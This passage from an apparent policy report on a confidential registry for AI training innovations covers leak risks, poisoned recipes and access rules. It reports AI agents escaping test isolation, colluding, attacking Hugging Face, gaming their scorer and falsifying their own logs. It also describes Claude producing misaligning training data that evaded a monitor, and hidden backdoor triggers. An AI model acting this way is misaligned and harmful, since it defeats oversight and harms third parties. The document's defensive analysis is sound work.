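The team took 38 of these from the framework for weights and added six. Two of the additions concern people (former employees, and conversation that draws out secrets), three concern watching or listening, and the sixth is poisoned training data that causes a model to pass on secrets later. The additions reflect how small an innovation can be, since a diagram of a new training method may fit on one whiteboard that a spy could photograph through a window, which is not possible with a file of model weights.

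The framework also divides attackers into five levels, called operational capacities.

| Level | People and time | Budget for one operation | Typical attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist |
| 2 | One capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Professional hacker looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Criminal syndicate or industrial spies |
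| 4 | A hundred specialists, one year, with help from a state | Up to $10 million | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
| 5 | A thousand specialists, several years, with a state's full support | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, on their top priorities |

Level 3 also includes insiders, such as a disgruntled senior researcher. They have far less money than a syndicate, but they start with access.

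The experts thought some attacks were feasible even for a hobbyist (level 1), including using exposed passwords, exploiting badly configured systems, deceiving staff, learning secrets from former employees, and tampering with common software packages. These attacks need little skill because they mostly rely on the defender's mistakes.

### Why people worried the experts most

Workshop participants consistently ranked human intelligence, meaning espionage through people, as the highest-priority threat. AI researchers generally value open discussion, and technical questions from strangers at conferences are normal. Researchers may not know which details their employer wants to protect, so a skilled questioner can get an innovation from someone who doesn't notice revealing it. Former employees may also reveal company secrets without realising they are secret.

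Spying on people at work is also easy. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment at 46 companies in eight countries, in which testers saw sensitive information in 91 per cent of attempts. About half of the attempts took less than fifteen minutes. The experiment did not measure how often rivals try this.

A registry would find it harder than an AI company to deal with leaks. The company can train its researchers, review their conference talks and notice when one seems unhappy. The registry would have a contract with the licensee, but it would not have hired the licensee's engineers and might never meet them outside the reading room.

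### Compartments and what they cost

Nobody can lock up what people know, so RAND's team focuses on limiting how much each person knows. Compartmentalisation divides information so that each person or system can access only the part they need. This leaves fewer places where a thief can find the whole secret, and limits what the thief gains from any one theft. The experts strongly agreed that compartmentalisation was the foundation for protecting innovations.

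The team show how it works with an imaginary company that owns a training recipe much like A. Dr Chen, who works on training data, wants to know how the recipe's savings depend on the data. In a company without basic controls, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can see, and Chen downloads it to her laptop. The same request goes differently at each of five "insight security levels". Each level includes the measures from the levels below it and is meant to stop the attacker with the same number.

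**Level 1** adds ordinary security that staff hardly notice, such as two-step login, encrypted communications and software that detects intruders. Chen can still read the whole recipe, and so can anyone who steals an employee's login.

**Level 2** requires role-based permissions, centrally managed phones and laptops, security training and a proper procedure for people who leave. Only the recipe's team can open its folder. Chen asks her manager, who gets her a summary of how the savings vary with the data. She waits a little longer for an answer, and the arrangement depends on managers using good judgement.

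**Level 3** formalises this habit. Each compartment has a code name, a list of authorised people and its own confidentiality agreement. Staff cannot use personal devices or USB sticks for research, and software looks for unusual behaviour. If somebody with access to the recipe sends a summary to another compartment, leaving out the techniques, the transfer triggers an alert because the two compartments have never exchanged anything before. RAND's team expect such rules to cause noticeable friction, although security-conscious defence contractors already follow similar ones.

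**Level 4** affects staff's personal lives as well as their work. Staff leave their phones outside, go through exit screening, need approval for foreign travel and must report relationships that could expose them to pressure. Each compartment has its own encryption keys, and the most sensitive workloads run on machines with no connection to the internet. Two people must approve Chen's summary, which carries a mark unique to her, and software tracks any document she derives from it.

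**Level 5** puts the most sensitive compartments in separate shielded buildings with separate suppliers. Staff there hold security clearances, cannot work from home and may have to live on site. Chen does not know who works on the recipe, and two people supervise the delivery of her summary on a storage device. Such facilities take years to build and might need government help. The team say only that level 5 "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations by the strongest states.

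A registry could borrow much of level 3 without great difficulty, giving each entry its own compartment. The higher levels conflict with its purpose of sharing innovations. Level 5 restricts access to people cleared by a single country, which would rule out most foreign licensees. It also forbids combining ideas from its top compartments, but researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas, and this is one reason to consult a registry.

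### What twenty experts can establish

The experts largely agreed about the first two levels, which consist mainly of standard good practice, but disagreed about expensive physical measures such as soundproof rooms. Each group took the attacks it knew best most seriously. Some specialists in conventional cybersecurity doubted that the physical measures were worth the money, while most of those from the intelligence world thought them essential against states.

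The mix of participants may have affected the finding about human channels. Three specialised in human intelligence attacks, but only one was an expert in AI research and only one in AI safety. A different group might have ranked the threats differently, or better judged which techniques could be conveyed in a conversation. The participants also worked from RAND's existing categories, so their answers are not an independent check on the framework.

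The scores measure feasibility, so an attack that every expert considers possible gets a high score even if it almost never happens. The main text says the full scores are in an appendix, but the appendix contains Dr Chen's story instead, so readers cannot see how close the votes were. The study is a good checklist of ways an innovation could leak, but it gives no leak rate that a registry could use to decide how many readers to allow.

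### The arithmetic of readers

Without a measured rate, an invented one can at least show how the risk grows. If each reader has probability *p* of leaking an entry in a year, and the *n* readers act independently, then

chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

When *p* is 1 per cent, the yearly risk of a leak is 9.6 per cent with ten readers and 63.4 per cent with a hundred. Adding years has the same effect as adding readers, so the risk with ten readers over five years is 39.5 per cent. Choosing readers carefully reduces the risk about as much as limiting their number. If a hundred readers each have a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking in a year, the yearly risk is 9.5 per cent, almost the same as with the original ten.

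The 63.4 per cent chance of a leak assumes that the hundred readers' risks are independent. If all the readers use the same reading software, and the only danger is a flaw that would expose every one of them at once, each reader's risk could still be 1 per cent, but the chance of any leak would also be 1 per cent. For a given individual risk, shared causes make leaks rarer but larger. If the same software also displays every other entry, that one flaw could expose the whole registry.

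The formula also assumes that every reader is equally likely to leak. If ninety of the hundred would never leak and ten have a 10 per cent risk each, the chance of at least one leak is 65.1 per cent, slightly higher than before. Removing those ten would eliminate the risk, but nobody knows who they are. A spy doesn't know either, but only needs to find one of them, perhaps by looking for debts or a grievance. A longer list of readers gives the spy more candidates.

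*p* is also unlikely to stay the same as the list grows. A reader on a list of five hundred may feel safer than one on a list of five, who knows that suspicion will fall on them quickly. *p* depends on the value of the entry too, since somebody will try harder to bribe a reader of B than a reader of a minor tuning trick. The formula is therefore more useful for comparing short lists with long ones than for predicting a leak.

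### Fewer copies, but one target

A registry could reduce the number of places that hold each secret, but it would also gather many companies' secrets in one place. Whether this is safer depends mostly on what would happen without the registry.

As another invented example, suppose fifty companies have one innovation each, and any company holding a full copy has a 5 per cent chance of leaking it in a year. The registry is better guarded, with a 1 per cent chance of a breach that exposes everything.

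| Arrangement | Yearly risk for one innovation | Expected number leaked per year, of fifty |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody shares | 5% | 2.5 |
| Each owner gives copies to four licensees | 22.6% | 11.3 |
| The registry holds one copy, and licensees use it only as a service | 6.0% | 3.0 |

The registry leaks far fewer innovations than ordinary licensing but slightly more than secrecy, because the owner still keeps a copy that can also leak. A registry therefore reduces the danger if companies would otherwise share innovations directly with each other, but adds to it if they would otherwise keep them secret. On these numbers, the yearly chance of a total breach would have to reach 18.5 per cent before the registry leaked as many innovations as direct licensing.

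However, the averages make the registry look safer than it is, because a breach would give one thief all fifty innovations at once, and many of them would work together. Two recipes that each cut the cost of training to a third could together cut it to a ninth if their effects combine fully.

The collection would also attract stronger attackers. If each innovation alone justifies a $1 million operation, fifty in one place could justify one costing $50 million, which is beyond the budget of RAND's level 4. The 1 per cent risk would then rise as the registry grew, unless its security improved as fast.

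It is probably best to leave the recipes with their owners, who have to keep a copy of B anyway. The registry could then hold only each sealed file's fingerprint, its catalogue description and the rules for access. Where the registry has to run an entry as a service, it could give that entry its own keys, machines and staff, so that a thief would need a separate operation for each one. The central list of readers would still need strong protection, because a spy who obtained it would know exactly whom to approach.

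### AI agents as readers

Many of the readers would be AI systems. Engineers already use coding assistants that search a company's files and suggest code. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that such an assistant can get around access controls without anyone intending it. An assistant that can search everything may suggest part of B to an engineer who isn't allowed to open it. They cite a 2025 demonstration in which a flaw in GitHub Copilot Chat, a widely used assistant, exposed source code and secret keys from private projects.

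An AI assistant should have no more access than the person it is helping, and nothing it reads for one person should remain available when it helps the next. RAND's team also advise against training widely available models on sensitive techniques, which the models might later reveal. At level 4, they would forbid developers to use outside companies' coding assistants for work on these techniques.

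The registry can run an AI reader on an isolated machine, let it read B, take a short answer and delete everything else. This is an advantage over a human engineer, who cannot forget B on request. But calculations that treat readers as independent fit AI systems badly, because a thousand copies of one model have the same weaknesses. An input that makes one copy reveal B will probably work on the others.

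### AI agents as intruders

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of AI agents in experiments on a cybersecurity test and intended to keep them fully isolated from one another, but in July 2026 that isolation failed badly. According to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that investigated the incident with the evaluation group METR, about 1,200 of the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

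*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes how the agents worked together for days to trick the system that scored their test. They were not looking for trade secrets, but an agent told to improve a model would have an obvious use for A or B. Isolation also failed when separate agents pooled their efforts, a possibility that the formula for independent readers leaves out.

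Redwood's researchers received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts for their investigation, but Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The findings are therefore strong evidence about that week but weaker evidence about what came before or after. The Decoder reported that METR had documented dozens of further incidents across the major AI companies, and Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concluded that AI labs could no longer guarantee that agents would stay inside their test environments.

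Cybersecurity Dive reported that the agents found ways to falsify or delete the transcripts of their own activity. A registry that lets agents read its entries should therefore keep its logs on a separate system that the agents cannot reach.

Agents can also attack from outside, on somebody's instructions. In December 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute published results from its hardest simulated company network, which had stronger defences than its earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. According to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both of these OpenAI models broke into the network in every completed run, without human help. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

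RAND's attacker levels assume that a more capable attack needs more people, time and money. A $50 run is well within a level 1 hobbyist's budget, yet it defeated a network after security reviewers had checked the design. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against cyberattacks, so an ordinary customer could not simply repeat the run. But someone who obtained an equally capable model without safeguards could attempt many such attacks for very little money.

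The test was easier than attacking a well-run registry would be. Thesis9 notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Active defenders could make a large difference. In an earlier evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model succeeded in every simulated network attack but in only 52 per cent of the tasks that tested evasion. Irregular also found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Even so, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wanted organisations to reassess their resilience immediately.

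These results make part of the RAND framework look dated, because its workshop took place well before these models existed. Human channels may still be the easiest way to steal B, but a digital attack no longer requires a skilled team. RAND put machines without an internet connection at level 4, as a defence against intelligence agencies. A registry should probably keep any sealed entry on such machines, even if level 3 is enough in other respects, and put only the catalogue online. Licensees would then have to travel to a reading room or wait for staff to carry out their requests. This is a minor drawback for an entry like B but a more serious one for A, whose value fades within about a year.

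## Harmful entries and flaws that spread through sharing

A registry could keep every secret and still harm its licensees if some of its recipes were bad. Security specialists distinguish confidentiality, which is about who can read an entry, from integrity, which is about whether the entry matches its description. Encryption and reading rooms protect confidentiality. A hash helps a little with integrity, because a licensee can use it to check that nobody has altered B since its owner deposited it, but it can't reveal whether B was harmful from the start.

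Somebody could deposit a poisoned version of B that improves a model as promised but also plants a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a certain trigger. An entry deposited in good faith could have a flaw that nobody has noticed. An entry could also work exactly as described and make models harder to oversee. For example, a method that let a model reason in internal numbers instead of written words might save money, but people could no longer monitor the model by reading its reasoning. All of these entries could do well in a test of ability and cost.

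### Malicious skills in public registries

Public registries of agent skills are the closest observed case. Skills often contain code as well as instructions. Most of these registries let anyone publish a skill, and an agent that installs one usually runs it with full access to its user's files.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, collected 98,380 skills from two registries in January 2026. They searched these for suspicious patterns and ran the 4,287 matches in an isolated environment stocked with fake passwords. Two researchers then examined the 762 that had done something suspicious and confirmed 157 as malicious. In a larger scan, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MalSkills*, flagged 620 skills and confirmed 400 by hand. Koi Security audited every skill on the ClawHub registry, according to VPN Central's *OpenClaw adds VirusTotal scanning to block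 malicious ClawHub skills*.

| Scan | Skills examined | Confirmed malicious | Share | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi Security, ClawHub | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% | ClawHub began scanning all skills the same month |
| Liu and colleagues, two registries | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% | The registries removed all 157 |
| Wang and colleagues, seven registries | 150,108 | 400 | 0.27% | Confirmation still pending at publication |

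Most of the difference between the rates comes from one attacker. Koi Security linked 335 of its 341 malicious skills to a single campaign, and without them the rate on ClawHub would have been 0.24 per cent, close to the others. Liu and colleagues also traced more than half of their cases to one actor. *MalSkillBench* (2026) classified 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and also found that most came from a few large campaigns. A secure registry that checked depositors' identities and charged for each entry would stop most bulk uploading, but it would do much less against a patient attacker with one convincing entry.

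The figure of 157 is a lower bound. Liu and colleagues re-examined a tenth of the candidates they had not confirmed and found that 1.9 per cent were attacks they had missed, which implies about eighty more in the full set. Another 93 per cent of that sample contained dormant triggers that the one-minute test had not set off.

Outside the big campaigns, careless entries may be more common than hostile ones. TechInformed's *OpenClaw adds VirusTotal scanning for ClawHub skills* reported that the security company Snyk had found critical flaws exposing passwords or similar secrets in 283 of 3,984 ClawHub skills, or 7.1 per cent. VirusTotal (2026), Google's malware-scanning service, found that many of the skills it flagged were insecure rather than malicious.

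ClawHub's operator, OpenClaw, responded by having VirusTotal scan every published skill. The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026) described how the system looks up each skill's hash in a database of known files and analyses the contents if it finds no match. ClawHub approves skills that appear benign, puts warnings on suspicious ones, blocks malicious ones, and rescans everything daily. The rescans matter because a skill can change after approval. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* described attackers who cloned skills and added the malicious code later.

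Scanners have missed many malicious skills. On the *MalSkillBench* test set, one widely used scanner caught 29 per cent of them and another caught 9 per cent. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a malicious skill that had got past both of ClawHub's scanners because its file was too large for them. In June 2026 the security firm AIR tested the system with a harmless fake skill, which passed scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA and, by AIR's own count, reached 26,000 agents (Constantin, 2026, *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*).

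These rates do not carry over to a registry of training recipes, which would have far fewer depositors, all of them identified. But a bad recipe would be harder to detect than a bad skill, which often misbehaves soon after someone runs it. The recipe's harm would appear in the model trained with it, perhaps months later and only on prompts that nobody thought to try.

### Poison that passes inspection

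A post-training recipe like B often comes with example conversations or instructions for generating them. Two experiments from late 2026 show how the obvious check, screening these examples for anything harmful, can fail.

Anthropic researchers tried to defeat a screen of this kind in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026). They asked Claude, the company's own model, for training examples that would make a small test model misaligned, meaning that it behaved in ways its developers did not want. The examples also had to get past a monitor like the ones in Anthropic's production systems. Claude could practise against the monitor and, given enough attempts, succeeded, mostly by hiding the behaviour in fiction and role-play.

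The experiment deliberately favoured the attacker, since screening is only one of Anthropic's defences and a real attacker might not have the monitor to practise on. This suggests that a registry should limit how often depositors can resubmit a rejected entry and should not tell them exactly what the screen flagged. If a depositor has had a copy of the screen, passing it is only weak evidence that the entry is safe.

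Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found a problem that even a perfect screen of the deposited examples might miss. They told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, containing no German, for a user called Michael. A second model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. But when they added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, the second model answered in German 72 per cent of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

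The likely explanation is that the first 5,000 examples are ambiguous. The name and the task always occur together, so the data doesn't show which one goes with German, and training tends to link German to the task. This link has no visible effect in ordinary conversation. The added lists show the same task without the German influence, so the name becomes the better explanation for the German.

A registry could therefore test B's examples alone, find nothing wrong, and pass them to a licensee who creates the backdoor by mixing them with clean data. The registry has to test a mixture like the one the licensee will use. Licensees keep their data secret too, but the registry could combine both datasets inside a secure enclave. Clarke and colleagues also suggest removing features that identify where examples came from, such as names and templates, before mixing them, but they had not tested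 this remedy.

Both findings come from research settings. Anthropic never deployed the models from its experiment. Clarke and colleagues worked mostly with two small open-weight models and data made for the study. They did not test full fine-tuning of larger models or the initial training of any language model.

### Honest recipes with hidden flaws

Some of the same results apply to recipes that nobody has poisoned. Inoculation prompting is a safety technique in which developers ask for a bad behaviour during training so that the model links the behaviour to the request and behaves well when the request is absent. Clarke and colleagues used it on examples of a model gaming its tests, mixed with ordinary examples that did not include the request. With the request in the prompt, 15.7 per cent of the trained model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 4.3 per cent before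 training. With an ordinary prompt the rate was 4.5 per cent, so a developer who tested only ordinary prompts would have seen almost no change.

A recipe can also pass on the habits of a particular model. In many recipes, a "student" model learns from example answers written by a "teacher" model. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (2026), Engels and Nanda of Google DeepMind studied unwanted traits that survived the removal of bad examples. Two of these traits, confusion about the date and a tendency to blackmail in a highly contrived test, came largely from the teacher. For some small sets of prompts, having another teacher write the answers removed the trait, but deleting the prompts did not.

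An entry should name every model that helped generate its data. An instruction such as "use model X to write the examples" may pass X's traits to every licensee's model, and inspecting the examples may not reveal those traits.

### When five developers share one flaw

Suppose five developers each use their own method, and each method has a 10 per cent chance of containing a serious flaw. If the flaws are independent, the chance that at least one developer is affected is 41 per cent, but the chance that all five are is only one in 100,000. If they all license the same method instead, the chance of a flaw falls to 10 per cent, but any flaw affects all five, which is called correlated failure. The expected number of developers affected is 0.5 in both cases.

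Sharing is more dangerous if five failures at once do more than five times the harm of one. They might, since customers of one faulty model can switch to another, and a sound model can help find what is wrong with a faulty one. As an illustration, let the harm grow with the square of the number affected, so that one failure costs 1 and five together cost 25. The expected harm is then:

- separate methods: 5 × 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.5² = 0.7
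- one shared method: 0.1 × 25 = 2.5

To break even, the developers would have to reduce the shared method's chance of a flaw from 10 per cent to 2.8 per cent. This might be realistic, because they could jointly fund one thorough investigation instead of five quick ones.

Five developers who adopt the same method would also be more likely to notice a flaw in it than one working alone. If each has a 30 per cent chance of finding the flaw within a year, and they look in different ways, the chance that at least one finds it is 83 per cent. The registry can then send the fix to all five.

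The comparison is also a little unfair to sharing, because the five separate methods were probably not independent. Developers read the same public research and may use the same datasets or teacher models. Two developers could separately arrive at the same flawed recipe, and if both keep it secret, neither can warn the other.

Correlated failure is a particular problem for C, the monitoring technique. If every developer relied on C, a model that learned to evade it at one company could probably evade it at the others. Developers should use C alongside other monitors, preferably not the same set at every company.

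### Vetting and recall

The easiest check is signed provenance, in which the owner signs the entry's hash. The signature later proves who deposited the entry and that nobody has changed it. The signature has to cover the whole package. In a campaign that began in July 2026, fake "improved" skills carried a genuine, validly signed updater for the text editor Notepad++, which loaded a malicious file placed beside it. The attacker also used a stolen login token to plant the package in twenty real developers' projects, according to ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026). A signature doesn't protect against a stolen signing key or an honest mistake.

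Replication by a second team is a much stronger check. The team would train one model with the recipe and another without it, then compare their abilities, their behaviour and how easily people can monitor them. This is affordable for B, but a full test of A costs as much as a large training run, so the team would probably test A on smaller models and might miss a flaw that appears only at full scale.

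Passing many tests shows only that a model rarely fails on prompts like those tested. If a model passes all of 3,000 independent tests, its failure rate on such prompts is probably below 0.1 per cent (with 95 per cent confidence). But the German-speaking model in Clarke and colleagues' experiment would have passed any number of tests that did not mention Michael.

Staged adoption limits the damage from flaws that the tests miss. One licensee uses the recipe first, on a model with few users, while the others wait. A three-month trial would use up about a quarter of A's thirteen-month advantage, so A's licensees would press for a shorter one, though B's have less reason to hurry.

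The last safeguard is to recall an entry by notifying licensees to stop using it. Cases from public skill registries show that a recall can be incomplete. By late November, the account behind the fake skills was gone, but AIR still counted 487 public copies of the package. One malicious skill was still on another registry, marked as having passed three security audits. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) describes attackers republishing the same skill under new names, which evades any recall that lists only the original. Removing a skill also may not undo its effects. One skill in the *MalSkillBench* collection changed the agent's setup so every later session ran the attacker's code, even if the user never opened the skill again.

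Recalling a flawed training recipe would be harder still. Deleting the recipe would not fix the models already trained with it, and their developers might have to retrain them. Other models trained on those models' outputs may have the flaw too. The registry would need a record of every model trained with each entry and every model trained on their outputs. Licensees would have to keep this record up to date, and many would regard the information as a trade secret.

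### Secrecy and the number of reviewers

This vetting works better with more people, but each additional person makes it harder to keep the entry secret. Suppose each reviewer has an independent 30 per cent chance of finding a flaw. Five reviewers would find it 83 per cent of the time and ten would find it 97 per cent of the time, so the second five add 14 percentage points while nearly doubling the risk of a leak. They add even less if all the reviewers run the same tests. A small group of reviewers who use different methods is probably the best choice for B.

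Compartmentalisation also makes reviewing harder. Wang and colleagues describe a skill for diagnosing computer problems with three main files. The instructions told the agent to prepare a bundle of diagnostic files, the settings file added the user's cloud passwords to the bundle, and a script sent it to the attacker. A reviewer who could open only one file might have approved the skill. At least one reviewer of A or B therefore has to read the whole recipe.

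Security researchers have long distrusted secrecy as a defence. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, trace the argument to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military communication system should remain secure even if the enemy steals it. They accept that hiding a system can make an attacker's work harder, but they object to relying on this, because the flaws exist whether or not anyone publishes them, and fewer people can find and fix them. They also cite Bruce Schneier's caveat that open code is safer only if people study it and its developers fix the flaws those people find.

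The argument fits some parts of a registry better than others. When researchers publish a flaw in a program, its maker can issue a patch that largely protects anyone who installs it. If somebody publishes B, however, nobody can patch the open-weight models that people have already downloaded. Under Kerckhoffs' rule, the secret part is a key, which its owner can replace after a theft, but nobody can replace an idea that others have learned.

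The registry could reasonably publish its own software and vetting procedures and invite outsiders to attack them, while keeping dangerous recipes sealed. It should also keep its actual test questions secret and change them often, because Claude's success against Anthropic's monitor came after practice. C, usually the safest of the three to publish, should have as many outside reviewers as possible.

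Warnings about flaws are harder to handle. Security researchers usually tell a program's maker about a flaw first and publish the details later, so that the maker has time to fix it. A registry could also warn its licensees first, but publishing the details later might reveal how the recipe works. If it never publishes them, a developer who discovered the same recipe independently will go on using it without knowing about the flaw.

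## Who would be let in, and who would decide

Each additional reader makes it easier to find flaws in an entry but also makes a leak more likely, so a registry has to decide exactly what each party may do. "Access" covers four separate rights: to know that an entry exists, to read it, to use the innovation without reading it, and to grant any of these rights to someone else.

How far the rights to read, use and grant access overlap depends on the innovation. Anyone who has read B, the cheap post-training method, can also use it, because it works on models that are free to download. A university that had read A, the recipe that cuts training compute threefold, would still need a large computing cluster to use it. A custodian with a share of B's key can help decide who opens the file without ever reading it or using the method.

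The right to grant access is also the easiest to give away by accident. If the registry admits ten licensees to A and each may admit three contractors, up to forty organisations could have the recipe, and the registry will have checked only ten.

### One way to divide the rights

The table shows one possible allocation for the three invented examples. No existing organisation uses it. "Service" means using the innovation without reading it. "Test results" means that the registry applies B to a model and reports what the improved model can do, but keeps its weights.

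| Party | A, the training recipe | B, the post-training method | C, the monitoring technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading developers | Read, under licence | Service | Read |
| Smaller firms | Read, if they meet the same security standard | Service | Read |
| Open-weight developers | Read, case by case | Test results for their own models | Read |
| Safety researchers | Know | Service, on the registry's machines only | Read |
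| Evaluators | Read, if they are vetting the entry | Read, a few named people | Read |
| Home government | Know, including the size of the saving | Test results, and a few named officials read | Read |
| Foreign bodies | Know, if their government is an ally | Warnings based on test results | Read |
| Who may grant access | The owner | The owner and the registry together | Anyone who has it |

Access to A is mostly a commercial question. A leading developer can use the recipe, pay for it and guard it, and would probably match it within about a year anyway. Governments need to know only how much compute it saves, so that they can correct their compute thresholds. An open-weight developer that trains with A doesn't reveal the recipe by releasing the model, but it does give everyone a stronger model than it could otherwise have trained. The registry should therefore ask how capable the planned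 model will be.

Access to B is harder to decide. Open-weight developers have the strongest reason to know what it does, though they may seem the least suitable people to have access because it works on their products. If the registry tests B on a model before the model is released, the developer can still delay the release or change the model, which it can't do afterwards. Leading developers and smaller firms get the same treatment because B needs no cluster and a company's size is a poor guide to how well it keeps secrets.

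Nearly everyone, including foreign companies, should get access to C, because a model that deceives its developer in one country can cause harm in another. If the full description would help someone build models that evade C, the registry could publish the method but show the exact settings only to evaluators.

### Who could run it

The companies that own the most valuable innovations could run the registry together. They already run a similar scheme for sharing information about dangers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to *FMF Information Sharing*, they agreed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities (such as jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards), threats (such as who is trying to break in, and how) and capabilities of concern (such as help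 with biological weapons).

In its *Progress Update* (2026), the Forum reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It said its arrangements protected intellectual property and complied with competition law, but gave no figures for how much members had shared.

The agreement does not cover innovations. C might count as a safety protocol, but A and B would fall outside the agreement. A company loses little by telling its rivals about a jailbreak, and may learn about one that works on its own models, whereas sharing A would give up about thirteen months of advantage. The Forum is good evidence that rivals can run a confidential channel, but not that they would share their best innovations through it.

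Competition law would also be a bigger problem. Meserole (2026), who directs the Forum, told a congressional subcommittee in *The AI Security Landscape* that effective sharing of security information depends on clear guidance about what antitrust and export-control law allows. The law is likely to be stricter with a club whose members jointly decide which competitors may buy a recipe that cuts training costs by two thirds.

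An independent non-profit would have less reason to favour one company over another. Albert (2025), in *Ethics Nexus*, proposed a small charity that would collect safety research from AI companies and universities, summarise it and pass it on. The proposal divides research into four tiers. Anyone could see public research. Discreet research would go to particular groups of members, such as university teams, and hidden research to vetted members, such as smaller AI companies. Protected research would usually go only to frontier companies. Members would sign non-disclosure agreements. The tiers are only guidelines, and authors would keep significant control over who sees their work.

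Albert would also let companies use their research exclusively for 6 to 18 months before sharing it more widely. This fits none of the three examples well. After 6 months, licensees of A would get about seven months of its advantage, and after 18 months they would get none. A would fall outside Albert's plan anyway, because the plan is for safety research. Delaying C by even 6 months would leave other developers without a useful monitor for that time. B might be dangerous to share no matter how long its owner waited.

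Under this plan, members who contribute more would see more, which would give companies a reason to join. Regulators would count as observers and, like the general public, receive only "sanitized" summaries. An office responsible for B's risks would need more than that. The charity would start with fewer than ten staff. A team that small could run a catalogue but would struggle to protect a sealed copy of A against a foreign intelligence agency.

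An international body would suit C well. It would also suit warnings about what B can do, because people can download open-weight models anywhere. But its computers would have to be in some country, and that country's government could order it to stop serving foreigners. Member states would probably also disagree about which of them may read B. An international body could therefore run a catalogue and pass on warnings more easily than it could hold the recipes.

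Unlike the other operators, a government office can run security checks on readers, prosecute leaks and pay for guarded buildings. It may also be able to use existing systems. Narayan (2026) suggested in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that American states could exchange confidential AI safety reports over a platform that financial regulators already use.

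The Congressional Research Service warned in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that gathering sensitive details of AI models in federal systems could make those systems a target for attackers. Representative Lori Trahan argued that AI oversight belongs in a civilian agency, where people can see and question it, and not in the national-security apparatus, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026).

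Splitting the job is probably best. Owners could keep their own recipes, to reduce the risk of a single large breach. A non-profit could run the catalogue and handle applications. A government office could veto new readers of entries like B, as long as it had to give reasons.

### Choosing users for restricted models in 2026

American companies and officials spent much of 2026 deciding who could use powerful AI models, though nobody has yet had to decide who could read a registry of innovations.

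At first, the companies decided who got access. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected partners, mainly in cybersecurity, so that they could find and fix software flaws sooner. OpenAI set up a similar consortium, Daybreak, for its own cybersecurity model. Quartz (2026) reported that both companies had used their own judgement in choosing who got access, and that large business customers were among the most common beneficiaries. Anthropic later offered one generation of its technology at two levels of access. The Brennan Center (2026) described Claude Fable 5 as the publicly accessible version of Claude Mythos 5.

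On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking abilities. Developers may then voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", and may work with the government to choose those partners. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

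Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government demanded that Anthropic cut off foreign access, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026), and Quartz reported that Anthropic had to withdraw both models worldwide. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later restored Mythos 5 for roughly 100 approved organisations. Quartz described Fable 5 as still restricted in the second half of July, but Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, placed the return of both models before OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.6 on 9 July.

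That launch had begun on 26 June with a limited preview. OpenAI said that the government had asked for this, and that the preview was for partners "whose participation has been shared with the government" (quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, 2026). The statement confirms that officials asked for a restricted launch and knew who the partners were, but not that officials chose the partners. Semafor, however, reported that the White House had asked OpenAI to limit the model to government-approved users.

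In mid-July, CNBC reported that a new programme called Gold Eagle would require Anthropic and OpenAI to get Washington's approval before bringing partners into a launch. The requirement would have covered the partner lists of Glasswing and Daybreak. The report relied on anonymous sources, two according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) and one according to Quartz. A White House official denied that the administration approves releases and said that decisions on their timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies".

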